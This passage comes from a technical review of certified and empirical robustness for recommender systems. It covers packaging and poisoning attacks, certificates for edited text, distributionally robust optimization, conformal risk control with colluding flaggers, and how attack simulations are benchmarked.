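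Users see one list, but the two models' raw scores are not comparable, so each model ranks the whole catalogue for a user. Warm videos keep their percentile from the warm model and cold videos keep theirs from the cold model. The final list is sorted by percentile.

The highest place a cold video can reach is the one it gets with the maximum score, ⟨h(u), ẑ⟩ + γ. Editing its packaging changes neither h(u) nor the other videos' cold scores, so no edit can place it higher in the cold ranking than this score does. A higher place there never leads to a lower one in the merged list, so no edit can place it higher in the merged list either.

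The published proof has a very small gap. The warm model in the experiments also takes packaging as input, so an edit may push warm videos down by one place in the warm ranking. This can move the attacked video up by at most one more place in the merged list. Leaving cold videos out of the warm ranking would close the gap.

### Results for different limits

The certified gain in the table is the rise from a video's original rank to its highest possible rank, averaged over users. Attack gains are also averages, and both types of gain are in percentile points.

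| System | Merged NDCG@10 | Cold Recall@100 | Strongest attack found | Certified gain | Pairs certified below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0469 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | – | – |
| γ = 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 31% |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 8% |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 1% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 0% |

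A pair is one video and one target group. At γ = 0.02, the certified bound is 1.4 times the effect of the strongest attack found, which is unusually close for a robustness proof. With the defence, cold recall is 50% higher and merged NDCG@10 is 4% lower.

Part of the remaining slack arises because the certificate assumes the worst cover and title for each user separately, although a real video shows everyone the same ones. The certified averages in *PORE* are pessimistic for the same reason.

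The choice of γ needs some caution. Wang and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 before seeing any results, and at that value the attack still gained 17.4 points. Their main claims use 0.02, the smallest nonzero value they tried. But setting γ = 0 stops packaging attacks completely and gives almost the same accuracy. The correction at γ = 0.02 raises cold recall by only 0.6 percentage points, which seems a small benefit for making the attack possible again.

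An average rise in percentile also doesn't show how often a video reaches the part of the list that people see. At γ = 0.02, attacks raised the share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 from 3.3% to 5.0%. Wang and colleagues give no certified limit on this share for Evidence-First Ranking, though they could calculate one from the same maximum scores.

### Adversarial training and a second dataset

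Wang and colleagues also used three methods to train models to resist edits while still using the packaging as input. AMR, a published method, adds harmful changes to the item features during training. UAT-MC, also published, coordinates such changes across pictures and text. Their own method, strategic training, repeatedly selects the most effective of 12 realistic edits for a video and trains the model to ignore it.

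| Training method | NDCG@10 | Cold Recall@100 | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0475 | 0.1133 | 29.2 |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 0.1485 | 2.4 |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 0.1418 | 16.5 |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 0.1135 | 16.4 |

AMR resisted this attack better than Evidence-First Ranking at γ = 0.02, but it lost 36% of NDCG@10. Adversarial training did much better when the ranker also used a learned vector for each warm video. In that setting, strategic training cut the gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points and barely changed NDCG@10 (0.0524 compared with 0.0530). Evidence-First Ranking allowed a gain of 5.4 points and had a lower NDCG@10 (0.0506) but higher cold recall (0.171 compared with 0.1276). It also certifies that the gain cannot exceed 7.5 points, whereas strategic training has no guarantee.

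A low attack gain can be misleading. One variant of strategic training penalised the model only when an edit raised a video's score. Attacks on the resulting model had a negative gain, but the model had learned to mark down anything that looked edited. When honest creators repeated their own title on the cover, their videos fell by 39.6 percentile points, compared with 10.3 under the undefended model.

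The second dataset, ShortVideo, has 3,687 users and 8,779 videos. With the same image and text encoder (SigLIP), γ = 0.02 reduced the attack gain from 31.6 to 5.0 points, with a certified maximum of 7.1. Cold recall was 0.0351 with the defence and 0.0352 without it. With another encoder, CLIP, the defence lowered cold recall from 0.0294 to 0.0247. The guarantee also held on this dataset, but the defence did not improve cold recall as it had on the first.

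### Edits to the video itself

The certificate assumes that the creator does not change the video body. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that replace part of a video with footage from one that is popular with the target group. For the body-only model, replacing 5% of the running time gained 3.4 percentile points and replacing half gained 23.9. The gains for Evidence-First Ranking differed from these by no more than the small effect of the packaging.

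They argue that a ranker should respond to such a change because the video contains different material, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem. That is reasonable for an honest re-edit, but a spammer can copy half a popular video with almost no effort, so the platform would still need a way to detect copies. The certificate also doesn't cover on-screen text that the text detector misses.

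### Bounds computed for a trained model and bounds built into it

The factorization-machine certificate can be computed for a platform's existing model without changing its recommendations. Whether it can prove a recommendation robust depends on the weights that training happened to produce. In the example with films G, H and J, it failed to certify a recommendation that was robust.

Evidence-First Ranking limits the score before training starts, without searching for a worst-case cover, but the platform has to replace its model for cold videos and decide which inputs to trust. Translating the limit on the score into places in the list also requires knowing how closely the videos' scores are packed. On MicroLens-100K, a score change of 0.02 or slightly more corresponded to up to 7.5 percentile points on average, or about 1,500 places.

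The restriction has to limit the score directly. Wang and colleagues also built a model that uses the packaging mainly to set the weight of each video frame, with a cap on how uneven the weights can be. Its certified gain was 46 to 50 percentile points, while the strongest attacks gained 13 to 15. The certified gain was at least 36.9 points in all 25 settings they tried.

Suppose a video has two equally long scenes, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 for a football fan and 0.1 and 0.4 for a cooking fan. With equal weights, the video scores 0.25 for both users. At a typical cap, the packaging can put 88% of the weight on either scene, so each user's certified maximum is 0.36. But a cover that achieves this for the football fan lowers the cooking fan's score to 0.14, so the same cover can't give both users their maximum.

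### Certificates for edited text

The closest certificates for item descriptions come from web search, where a model ranks documents for a query. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a ranking top-K robust if no edit can move a lower-ranked document into the top K. For a shop, this would mean no seller could get an item into a top-K list by rewording its description.

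One method replaces the words of a document with random synonyms many times and averages the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a seller swaps "cheap" for "inexpensive", and nine of the ten possible replacements for one are also replacements for the other. One can then pair the random versions of the two texts so that they agree on this word 90% of the time. After five such swaps, the whole texts agree 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time, so the average score can rise by at most 0.41. If the document in place K leads the next one by more than the largest possible rise for any lower document, such swaps cannot move a lower document into the top K.

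Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, which makes certificates hard to obtain. With a ranker based on the language model BERT, they certified the top ten for 9.5% of queries on passages averaging 58 words, and for 3.0% on documents averaging 1,129 words. The mean reciprocal rank on the longer documents fell from 0.443 to 0.364, even after they trained the ranker on text with random synonyms.

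The proof treats the query as fixed and does not use its contents, so it would also hold for a recommender that uses a user's history in place of the query, provided the scores lie between 0 and 1. It would not cover edits in which a seller adds a sentence or uses a word outside the synonym list.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the synonym list and lets the attacker substitute any word. It hides most of the words at random and averages the scores over many masked copies. Suppose a description has 60 words, each copy shows six of them, and a seller has changed three. At least one changed word is visible in 27.5% of copies, so the average score can rise by at most 0.275.

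The printed theorem multiplies this limit by the probability of drawing one particular mask, about one in 50 million here. That factor is a mistake, because a ranker that scores 1 when its input contains a changed word and 0 otherwise would raise the average by the full 0.275. The theorem also includes an average score that depends on the attack, and the method estimates this score from samples instead of bounding it for every attack.

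The paper therefore lacks a valid proof for its claim to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their text. With 18 of the 60 words changed, the corrected limit on the rise is 0.90, so very few leads would be large enough for a certificate. *RobustMask* looks more useful as an empirical defence. Hiding 60% of the words cut the success rate of keyword stuffing from 92.9% to 33.3%, with almost no loss of search quality on clean text.

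### Smoothing for the top k

The top-k certificate that Jia and colleagues proved for image classifiers could apply to a shop that recommends products from a customer's photograph. As in ordinary randomized smoothing, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the photograph. If a product comes first with probability p under this noise, then after a change of ℓ2 length R to the photograph, that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If any t rivals have total probability P of coming first, the same change can raise that total to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + R/σ). As in *PORE*, the least likely of those rivals has at most 1/t of the total.

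With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a product that comes first in 30% of the noisy copies will still come first in at least 15.3% after an attack. A single rival with 12% could rise to 25% and overtake it. But if the ten strongest rivals have 50% between them, their total can rise to at most 69.1%, so the weakest of the ten can have at most 6.9%. Since that is below 15.3%, the product is certain to stay in the top ten.

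Jia and colleagues proved that their radius is the best possible for Gaussian noise if one knows nothing else about the classifier, but it is still unsuitable for edited covers. A caption that changes a tenth of the pixels in a 224 × 224 colour image by half the brightness range makes an ℓ2 change of about 61, while the image certificates described earlier have radii of 3 or less.

### Neural, sequential and language-model recommenders

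Certificates for the neural recommenders in wide use are hard to find. One arXiv search on each topic found no recommender version of top-k smoothing, no certificate for sequential recommenders and no solver-based verification of a trained recommender. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no certificate for recommenders built on language models. These searches may have missed work that uses other terms, and no search on image-based recommenders was completed. The results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' review of earlier defences, which cites only two certified methods for recommenders, *PORE* and the factorization-machine certificate.

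*When to Trust AI* (2023) surveys general tools for certifying neural networks, including the logic solvers, mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound methods described in the first section. Size alone doesn't rule out using these tools on sequential recommenders, because the network that processes a user's history in Wang and colleagues' experiments has two layers, the same number as one of the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition.

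The inputs are a bigger obstacle. Verifiers usually work with small continuous ranges, such as a slight change in each pixel's brightness, but replacing one film in a history with another swaps its vector for an unrelated one. A range containing every film's vector would also contain countless inputs that no user could produce. A mixed-integer program could represent the choice of film exactly, but a history of 20 items from the MicroLens-100K catalogue would need about 395,000 yes-or-no variables.

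There are about 395,000 ways to replace one item in such a history, and a small network can process them all in batches, which gives an exact answer for one user. With two replacements there are 74 billion combinations, so a proof would need some kind of bounds.

Even a certificate for one replacement would be useful. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that changing a single item near the end of a history can dramatically alter a model's behaviour. The paper attributes this partly to early interactions having more influence on training, an effect CASPER also exploits, so models may become robust to changes in early items but remain sensitive to changes in recent ones. The paper's defence adjusts adversarial training for this difference. It outperformed standard adversarial training when items in the history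 were replaced, but it provides no certificate.

The defences for language-model recommenders are also empirical. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) describes a method that cleans up the user's history before the model reads it. The method builds graphs from other users' histories, then uses them to find items that look out of place and to retrieve information for correcting the prompt. Because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, it takes far less computation than retraining a large language model against attacks.

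*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists language-model detectors for edited item descriptions. One, P-Scanner, is trained to recognise suspicious titles using poisoned examples generated by another model. A seller can keep rewording a title until it passes such a detector. A limit like γ would still hold after any number of attempts, but the platform would have to score the item mainly on information the seller cannot rewrite so easily.

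## Guarantees under distribution shift

The certificates against fake users hold the genuine users' ratings fixed while an attacker adds fake ones. On a real site the genuine ratings also change, so the data shifts even without an attack. Guarantees under this kind of shift apply to averages over users, and they depend on how closely future data resembles past data.

### Four things that can change

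The user population changes when a film site opens in a country where musicals are more popular than in its home market, even if each person's tastes stay the same. Tastes change when a user has a child and starts looking for cartoons. The catalogue changes when a studio withdraws its films and the site adds 200 documentaries that nobody has rated. The items people see change when the site redesigns its home page to display classics instead of new releases. The model learned from clicks on the old page, where a film that never appeared got no clicks, however good it was.

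We can describe the data as a probability distribution over a user, an item on the page and the user's response. A new population changes how often each type of user appears, a new home page changes which items appear, and new tastes change the response to a given item. A new film had probability zero in the training data, so reweighting old examples cannot represent it.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

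Ordinary training minimises the average loss under the training distribution P. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead allows for every distribution Q within a chosen distance η of P, and minimises the largest expected loss among them:

min over θ of [ max over Q with D(Q ‖ P) ≤ η of E_Q[ℓ_θ] ],

where ℓ_θ is the loss of a model with parameters θ. When D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the inner maximum has a simple form. Pick any τ > 0 and let P* be P reweighted in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ), so that examples with high losses count for more. Writing out the divergence of Q from P* gives

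D(Q ‖ P*) = D(Q ‖ P) − E_Q[ℓ]/τ + ln E_P[e^(ℓ/τ)].

A KL divergence is never negative, and D(Q ‖ P) is at most η, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τη + τ · ln E_P[e^(ℓ/τ)].

The last term is the log-sum-exp form. The bound holds for every τ, and it is exact when P* lies on the edge of the ball, because Q can then equal P*. The best τ minimises the right-hand side, so the maximum over infinitely many distributions reduces to a search for one number.

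Suppose 80% of a site's users are horror fans and 20% are fans of musicals. Model 1 has an average loss of 0.2 on horror fans and 1.0 on fans of musicals, while Model 2 has losses of 0.4 and 0.5.

| Share of musical fans | Loss of Model 1 | Loss of Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (training data) | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1. The divergence between a 40% share and a 20% share is 0.105, so a ball with that radius contains every share from 20% to 40%, and DRO selects Model 2. For Model 1 the best τ is 0.82, and the two terms of the bound, 0.085 and 0.435, add up to the 0.52 in the table. If the mix never changes, choosing Model 2 raises the site's average loss by 0.06 with no benefit.

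The same ball covers some poisoning. If a tenth of the training accounts are fake, the distribution of genuine accounts diverges from the mixed data by at most ln(1/0.9), again about 0.105. The worst-case loss therefore limits the average loss on genuine users. Like Yan and Van Roy's bound, which contains the same logarithm, this guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from promoting one film.

If the training data had no documentary fans, no KL ball around it contains a distribution that does, because the divergence would be infinite. The calculation also uses a training sample in place of the true distribution, so a strict guarantee for future users would need an allowance for sampling error. The hardest part in practice is choosing η, since nobody knows how far the population will shift.

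### The softmax loss as a robust loss

Many recommenders already train with a log-sum-exp term. A site usually records clicks but not dislikes, so training treats films that Ana clicked as positives and a sample of the others as negatives. The softmax loss rewards the model for picking out a clicked film from these negatives. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BSL*, write it, apart from a constant, as

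−E_(i clicked)[f(u, i)] + τ · ln E_(j not clicked)[e^(f(u, j)/τ)],

where f(u, i) is the score of item i for user u and τ is a setting called the temperature. The second term is the log-sum-exp form, with the score of an unclicked item in the place of the loss. The softmax loss therefore penalises the highest average score that the unclicked items could have under any reweighting within a KL ball.

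Suppose three unclicked films have scores of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. The worst-case weights are 52%, 29% and 19% at a temperature of τ = 1, and 95%, 5% and 1% at τ = 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore enlarges the ball, in this case from a radius of 0.08 to 0.87. Wu and colleagues approximate the radius as the variance of the scores divided by 2τ². This is accurate at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.2 it gives 2.1, which exceeds the maximum possible divergence for three films, about 1.1.

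The radius depends on the scores, so it differs between users and changes during training even when τ is fixed. The ball covers only distributions of unclicked items for each user, so the softmax loss offers no protection against a change in the mix of users, such as a rise in the share of horror fans relative to fans of musicals.

Wu and colleagues argue that this robustness helps because random negatives include films that the user would enjoy but has not come across. They report accuracy more than 15% higher than with other common losses on data from Yelp and Amazon. The theory only partly explains this gain, because the worst-case weights fall mostly on unclicked films with high scores, which are the films Ana would most likely enjoy. If the ball is too large, training lowers the scores of good recommendations the most. They also warn that too low a temperature leads to implausible worst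 cases.

The proposed loss, BSL, applies the log-sum-exp structure to the clicked items as well. This gives the most weight to clicks on items the model already scores highly, so an accidental click counts for less. However, it optimises for the most favourable reweighting of the clicks, whereas a worst-case guarantee would require optimising for the least favourable one.

### Selecting a list when predicted ratings may be wrong

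DRO can also choose the list after the model has predicted the ratings. Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, treat a user's unknown ratings like the returns on a portfolio of shares. They take the predicted ratings μ̂ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records which items' ratings rise and fall together. One user rates too few items to estimate Σ, so they estimate it from everyone's ratings. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution of the ratings r that satisfies

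(E[r] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E[r] − μ̂) ≤ κ₁ and E[(r − μ̂)(r − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ κ₂Σ.

The κ₁ condition keeps the expected ratings inside an ellipsoid around the predictions, and the κ₂ condition limits how widely the ratings can spread around the predictions. The method then selects the N items with the highest expected total rating under the worst distribution in the set.

If the ratings are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of one star, κ₁ = 0.1 allows one film's expected rating to be wrong by 0.32 stars, or ten films' ratings by 0.1 stars each. With κ₁ = 5, the largest value in the experiments, the errors can be 2.2 stars for one film or 0.7 stars each for ten.

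Yanagi and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices, and picking the N largest entries of its solution. Their basic model has a much simpler form, which they do not mention. The expected total depends only on the expected ratings, and the condition on the spread restricts these to an ellipsoid of size κ₂. The worst-case total for a list is therefore

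(sum of predicted ratings) − √(κ · V),

where κ is the smaller of κ₁ and κ₂, and V is the variance of the list's total rating under Σ. (The experiments add regularization terms, so their results may still depend on both settings.)

This form shows why the method favours variety. Suppose a film and its sequel have predicted ratings of 4.5 and 4.4 with a correlation of 0.9, an unrelated film has a predicted rating of 4.2, and all the standard deviations are 1. With κ = 1, the worst-case total is 6.95 for the film and its sequel and 7.29 for the film and the unrelated one, so the method recommends the unrelated film instead of the sequel.

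The experiments used ratings of films (MovieLens-100k), songs (Yahoo! R3) and books (BookCrossing), with 568, 5,050 and 3,156 users after filtering. Training used a random 60% of each user's ratings. For each of 100 sampled users, the methods then chose three or five items from that user's test set. On all three datasets, the robust method spread its recommendations over more items than two portfolio methods at the same F1 score. It took up to 3.8 seconds per user on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for the simplest alternative.

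These results are about diversity, and they don't show that the lists hold up under a shift, because a random split gives training and test data the same distribution. The Yahoo! data include ratings of both randomly selected songs and songs users chose themselves, so a better test could have trained on the chosen songs and tested on the random ones. Choosing from items the user had already rated is also easier than choosing from a whole catalogue.

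### Limiting the share of bad recommendations

DRO has to assume a radius. Calibration does not need one because it tests the finished system on data from the population it will serve. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) uses calibration to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of returned items that are not good. An item counts as good if it is among the m best for the query, such as the top 20%.

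The method works with any ranking model. It scores each item by the average estimated probability that it beats another item, and returns every item with a score of at least λ. The length of the list therefore varies, and an uncertain model returns fewer items. To choose λ, one needs n calibration queries for which the right ranking is known. Starting at 0.99 and moving down in steps of 0.01, one computes

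(average share of bad items on the calibration queries) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and stops as soon as this reaches the target α. The method uses the last λ before that point.

The square root is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 can fall below its expected value. With δ = 10%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for 8,000 queries and 10.7 points for 100. Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance of an error, but the order of the tests prevents this here. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true rate is above α only if it accepts the first such threshold it tests, which happens with probability at most δ. The false discovery rate therefore exceeds α with probability at most δ, whatever the data distribution and however poor the model. A very poor model will meet this guarantee by returning few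 items or none, since an empty list contains no bad items.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on web search. They set the target α to 30% for Yahoo queries, using 8,000 for calibration, and to 50% for Bing queries, using 1,500. Over 100 random splits, the rate stayed within the guarantee and close to the target. They also used the room below the target to make lists more varied. The guarantee still held, and with at most three results per Yahoo query, this changed 40% of the lists and raised average diversity by 15%.

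### When calibration data stop being typical

The proof assumes that calibration queries and future queries are independent draws from one distribution. Related methods need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift violates both assumptions.

Suppose 20% of the items returned to horror fans and 60% of those returned to fans of musicals are bad. With the original mix of 80% horror fans and 20% fans of musicals, the overall rate of bad items is 28%, which meets a target of 30%. If the share of fans of musicals rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 36%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

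A limit on the shift would give a weaker guarantee. The share of bad items lies between 0 and 1, so its average can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the example this distance is 0.2, so the rate could not exceed 48%. This calculation covers changes in tastes as well as in the population, but it again requires guessing how far the distribution will move.

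Search benchmarks include a relevance ranking of the candidates for each query, but a shop only has data on how customers responded to what its old recommender displayed. A new threshold changes the recommended lists, and therefore the feedback available for the next calibration.

### Controlling unwanted videos

Feedback of this kind is the basis of a method for video platforms. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, define a list's risk as the share of its videos that the user flags with a button such as "Not Interested". A model estimates how likely the user is to flag each video, and a filter removes those above a limit before the ranking. A stricter filter corresponds to a higher threshold λ. Given Q calibration users, the method chooses the lowest λ for which

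(Q/(Q + 1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the calibration users' average risk. This is conformal risk control, and it guarantees that a new user's expected risk is at most α.

The added 1/(Q + 1) covers the worst case, in which the new user flags every video. Suppose one knew the new user's true risk and chose the lowest threshold that kept the average over all Q + 1 users at α or below. By exchangeability, the new user is equally likely to be any of the Q + 1, so their expected risk at that threshold is at most α. The threshold in use is based on the worst case, so it is at least as strict, and the same bound holds if a stricter filter never raises the risk. A filter that removes a good video before a bad one can violate this condition, so De Toni and colleagues suggest using the highest risk over all stricter thresholds instead.

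Filtering alone leaves short lists. The method fills the gaps with videos that the user has watched before and did not flag.

The experiments used KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and, according to the paper, the only public one with realistic feedback of this type. The study kept only the users who had flagged anything in a month, about 29% of those sampled, and 60% of these had flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. The filter reached or exceeded the target reduction when the replacements were videos the user had watched. It missed the target when it also used videos the user had skipped the first time, because some users flagged them on the second showing. The replacements had changed which items users saw, and calibration had not accounted for this.

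The method also assumes that people's preferences don't change. It controls flags rather than harm, so a user who never flags anything counts as having no risk, whatever the platform displays.

### Forty users who press "Not Interested"

A single threshold for everyone lets a few users affect the whole platform. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a group flags videos to degrade other people's recommendations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation, and the paper presents its work as a pre-deployment audit.

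If K of the Q calibration users collude and have an average risk of r, their theorem limits the honest users' expected risk to

max(0, α − K · r/(Q + 1)).

The colluders use up part of the permitted risk, so the filter becomes stricter for everyone else. Honest users flag so little that a small group of colluders can have this effect. Suppose honest users would flag 0.2% of their recommendations, and the platform wants to reduce this to 0.15%. If 40 of 4,000 calibration users each flag three of their 20 videos, their flags alone bring the average to 0.15%. The filter then has to keep tightening until it removes the videos that the group flagged.

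The theorem has an error that matters for another kind of attack. Its proof divides the honest users' total risk by the number of all users instead of the number of honest ones. The correct limit is

((Q + 1)α − K · r)/(Q + 1 − K),

which is above α whenever the colluders flag less than the target. The paper claims that collusion can only strengthen the guarantee, but accounts that flag nothing lower the average and loosen the filter. If half the calibration accounts are silent fakes, honest users may see twice the permitted share of unwanted videos. A platform can protect itself by multiplying its target by 1 − K/(Q + 1), which costs almost nothing when K is 1% of the users. Nothing so cheap protects it against accounts that flag too much.

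The experiment reused the KuaiRand data and a trained model from the 2025 study. De Toni and colleagues turned up to 1% of the calibration users, about 40 people, into colluders who flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. They recalculated only the threshold and measured the effect on honest test users. The most harmful strategy was to flag the videos the platform rated safest, because the filter removes these last. Other groups flagged videos with many likes, videos at the top of their lists, videos with a certain tag, or random videos.

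The 40 users lowered honest users' NDCG@20 by up to 20%. When about eight colluders each flagged 10% of their videos, flagging the safest videos lowered NDCG@20 by about 10% and Recall@20 by 60%, while flagging popular videos lowered them by 2% and 10%. These figures appear to be points on a scale of 100, because the paper's formula subtracts one score from the other without dividing by the original. Up to 80% of the recommendations became videos the user had already seen. The strongest attack requires the platform's internal risk scores, which ordinary users cannot see, and most alternatives did little damage unless the group flagged 10% of its videos.

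A group that flagged every video with one tag did not reduce that tag's exposure any more than a group that flagged the same number of random videos, because the threshold depends only on how many videos people flag. This result may not hold on a live platform, since the experiment never retrained the model that predicts flags. A live platform's model would learn from the new flags and could start rating every video with that tag as risky.

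Small groups can also have large effects without a shared threshold. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who reorder their playlists to promote a song. They call the influence disproportionate when the song's share of recommendations outside the group grows by more than its share of the training data. According to *With a Little Help From My Friends*, fans who controlled 0.01% of the training data could have disproportionate influence.

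### A separate threshold for each user

The proposed remedy is to calibrate each user's threshold on that user's own feedback, so that colluders affect only their own lists. Under the strongest attack, De Toni and colleagues found that this raised NDCG@20 by up to 0.3 and Recall@20 by up to 0.4 compared with the shared threshold, and almost eliminated the repeated videos. It also helps when nobody is malicious, because the 2025 study found that users who flag a lot make the filter stricter for those who rarely do.

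The formal guarantee is much weaker here, however, because Q is now the number of calibration interactions from one person. The dataset has just over 3 million interactions from 5,657 users, with about 15% used for calibration, so an average user has roughly 80 calibration interactions. The term 1/(Q + 1) alone is then 1.2%, but about 96% of users flag less than 1% of what they see, so the formula cannot certify even the risk they already have. The measured improvement is convincing empirically, but a proof for each user would require far more feedback. It would also assume that a person's responses are exchangeable over time, which fails when tastes change.

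### Average guarantees and worst-case certificates

An average risk of 5% can mean that 19 out of 20 users see no unwanted items while the other user sees only unwanted items. A poisoning certificate such as PORE's applies to Maya's own list, so the platform can check whether she has any protection.

PORE's certificate starts from one fixed rating matrix, so it doesn't limit how much a user's recommendation list changes when many genuine users join or her tastes change. Calibration gives a guarantee that covers new users without retraining, as long as they come from the same population. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can also cover a different population, but only within a chosen radius of the training distribution, and it bounds the loss rather than the contents of a list.

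The two guarantees also differ under attack. Calibration works even if fake users have already poisoned the ranking model, provided that the calibration feedback is honest. But an attacker who puts one film into every ten-item list changes the share of bad items by at most a tenth, as with list overlap, so the attack can succeed without violating a target of 30%. If the fake users arrive after calibration, the lists no longer come from the system that the site tested, and the guarantee lapses until the next calibration. PORE's certificate still holds in that case, up to the number of fake users it was computed for.

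## How robustness claims are tested

Most recommenders have no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness comes from simulated attacks. Researchers have to simulate attacks because they lack data on real fraudulent users, as Cheng and colleagues point out. The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation.

### The steps of a complete test

1. Split the genuine interactions into training, validation and test data.
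2. Train the recommender on the clean training data. Record its accuracy and how often the target items appear in users' lists.
3. Decide what the attacker knows, how many fake accounts they can create and how many items each account can rate. Generate the fake accounts within these limits.
4. Add the fake accounts to the training data and train the recommender again, with any defence in place.
5. Measure accuracy and the targets' exposure again, counting only genuine users.
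6. Repeat everything with other target items and random seeds.

The retraining in step 4 should include choosing settings such as the learning rate, because a platform under attack has no clean data to tune them on.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a paper on stronger attacks, follows most of these steps. It uses 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The number of fake accounts is 1% of the number of genuine users, and each fake account may interact with as many items as the average genuine user. The attacker promotes five randomly chosen items, and success is the share of genuine users whose top 20 recommendations include at least one of those items. Each result is an average over ten runs with different targets, fake accounts and seeds.

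Repeated runs matter because the effects are small. On MovieLens-1M, the graph-based model LightGCN recommended a target item to 4.17% of users without an attack, with a spread of 0.7 percentage points between runs. RevAdv, an optimised attack from 2020, raised this to 4.91%, a gain barely larger than the spread. Part of the spread probably comes from drawing different targets in each run. Measuring the gain within each run, using the same targets before and after the attack, would remove that part.

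Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the model and its parameters. Grey-box attackers know some of this, and black-box attackers typically learn by querying the system. *Spattack* (2025) criticises several earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the interaction data, which is often unrealistic. This assumption is less of a problem when testing a defence, since an attacker who knows more comes closer to the worst case.

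### From random profiles to optimised ones

In the simplest attack, fake users rate the target item and a random set of other items. In popularity-based attacks, also called bandwagon attacks, they also rate some bestsellers so that they resemble more real users. In segment attacks, they also rate items similar to the target, to reach users who like that kind of item.

Optimised attacks need a surrogate recommender, which the attacker trains to stand in for the real one. The attacker treats the fake users' interactions as adjustable numbers, calculates which adjustments would move the target item up in the surrogate's lists, and rounds the numbers back to ordinary clicks. Other attackers train a neural network to generate realistic fake profiles, or learn by trial and error from the real system's recommendations.

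A test with only simple attacks can miss a weakness. In the LightGCN experiment, the targets' exposure was 4.16% with random profiles and 4.18% with popularity-based profiles. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* proposes SharpAP, which raised exposure to 6.42% when added to RevAdv. At each step, SharpAP finds the small change in the surrogate's parameters that would weaken the attack most, then improves the fake users against this altered surrogate, so that they depend less on the details of one model. SharpAP added about 5% to the computing time.

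### Three toolkits

Three open-source toolkits automate parts of such tests. *RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers five kinds of disturbance, most of which need no attacker. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) focuses on fake users and ways to detect them. ShillingREC (Cheng and colleagues) tests attacks on both star ratings and clicks. The table describes the three teams' published experiments.

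| | RGRecSys | RecAD | ShillingREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | User subgroups, a changed mix of users, altered user features, random rating changes, missing data | Fake users, with or without a detector | Fake users |
| Models | Ten recommenders | Eight attacks, six detectors | Four recommenders, six attacks |
| Data | MovieLens-100k | MovieLens-1M, Yelp, Amazon games | MovieLens-100k, MovieLens-1M, CiaoDVD |
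| Metrics | NDCG and AUC (how reliably liked items rank above others) | Targets' exposure; detectors' precision and recall | Rating error; targets' exposure and NDCG |

RGRecSys has the widest range of tests, but its attack test only replaces 10% of the training ratings with random values. This imitates websites that trick a visitor's browser into submitting ratings. Because the new ratings aren't chosen to do damage, the test measures tolerance of noise.

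The toolkit's distribution-shift test trains models on data that are 74% from men and evaluates them on equal numbers of men and women. Every model did worse, but this was largely to be expected, because every model was less accurate for women in another of the toolkit's tests. For example, if NDCG is 0.30 for men and 0.25 for women, moving from the training mix to an equal one lowers the average from 0.287 to 0.275, even though accuracy for each group stays the same. Ovaisi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these examples.

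Testing for changes over time requires splitting the data by date. With a random split, the model may train on purchases made after the ones it has to predict. A better test would train the model on data up to the end of May, including some from fake accounts, and then measure its recommendations in June. Running the test with and without the fake accounts would separate the attack's effect from ordinary changes in taste. One search for benchmarks of this kind and for replication studies from 2025 and 2026 found none, though it may have missed some.

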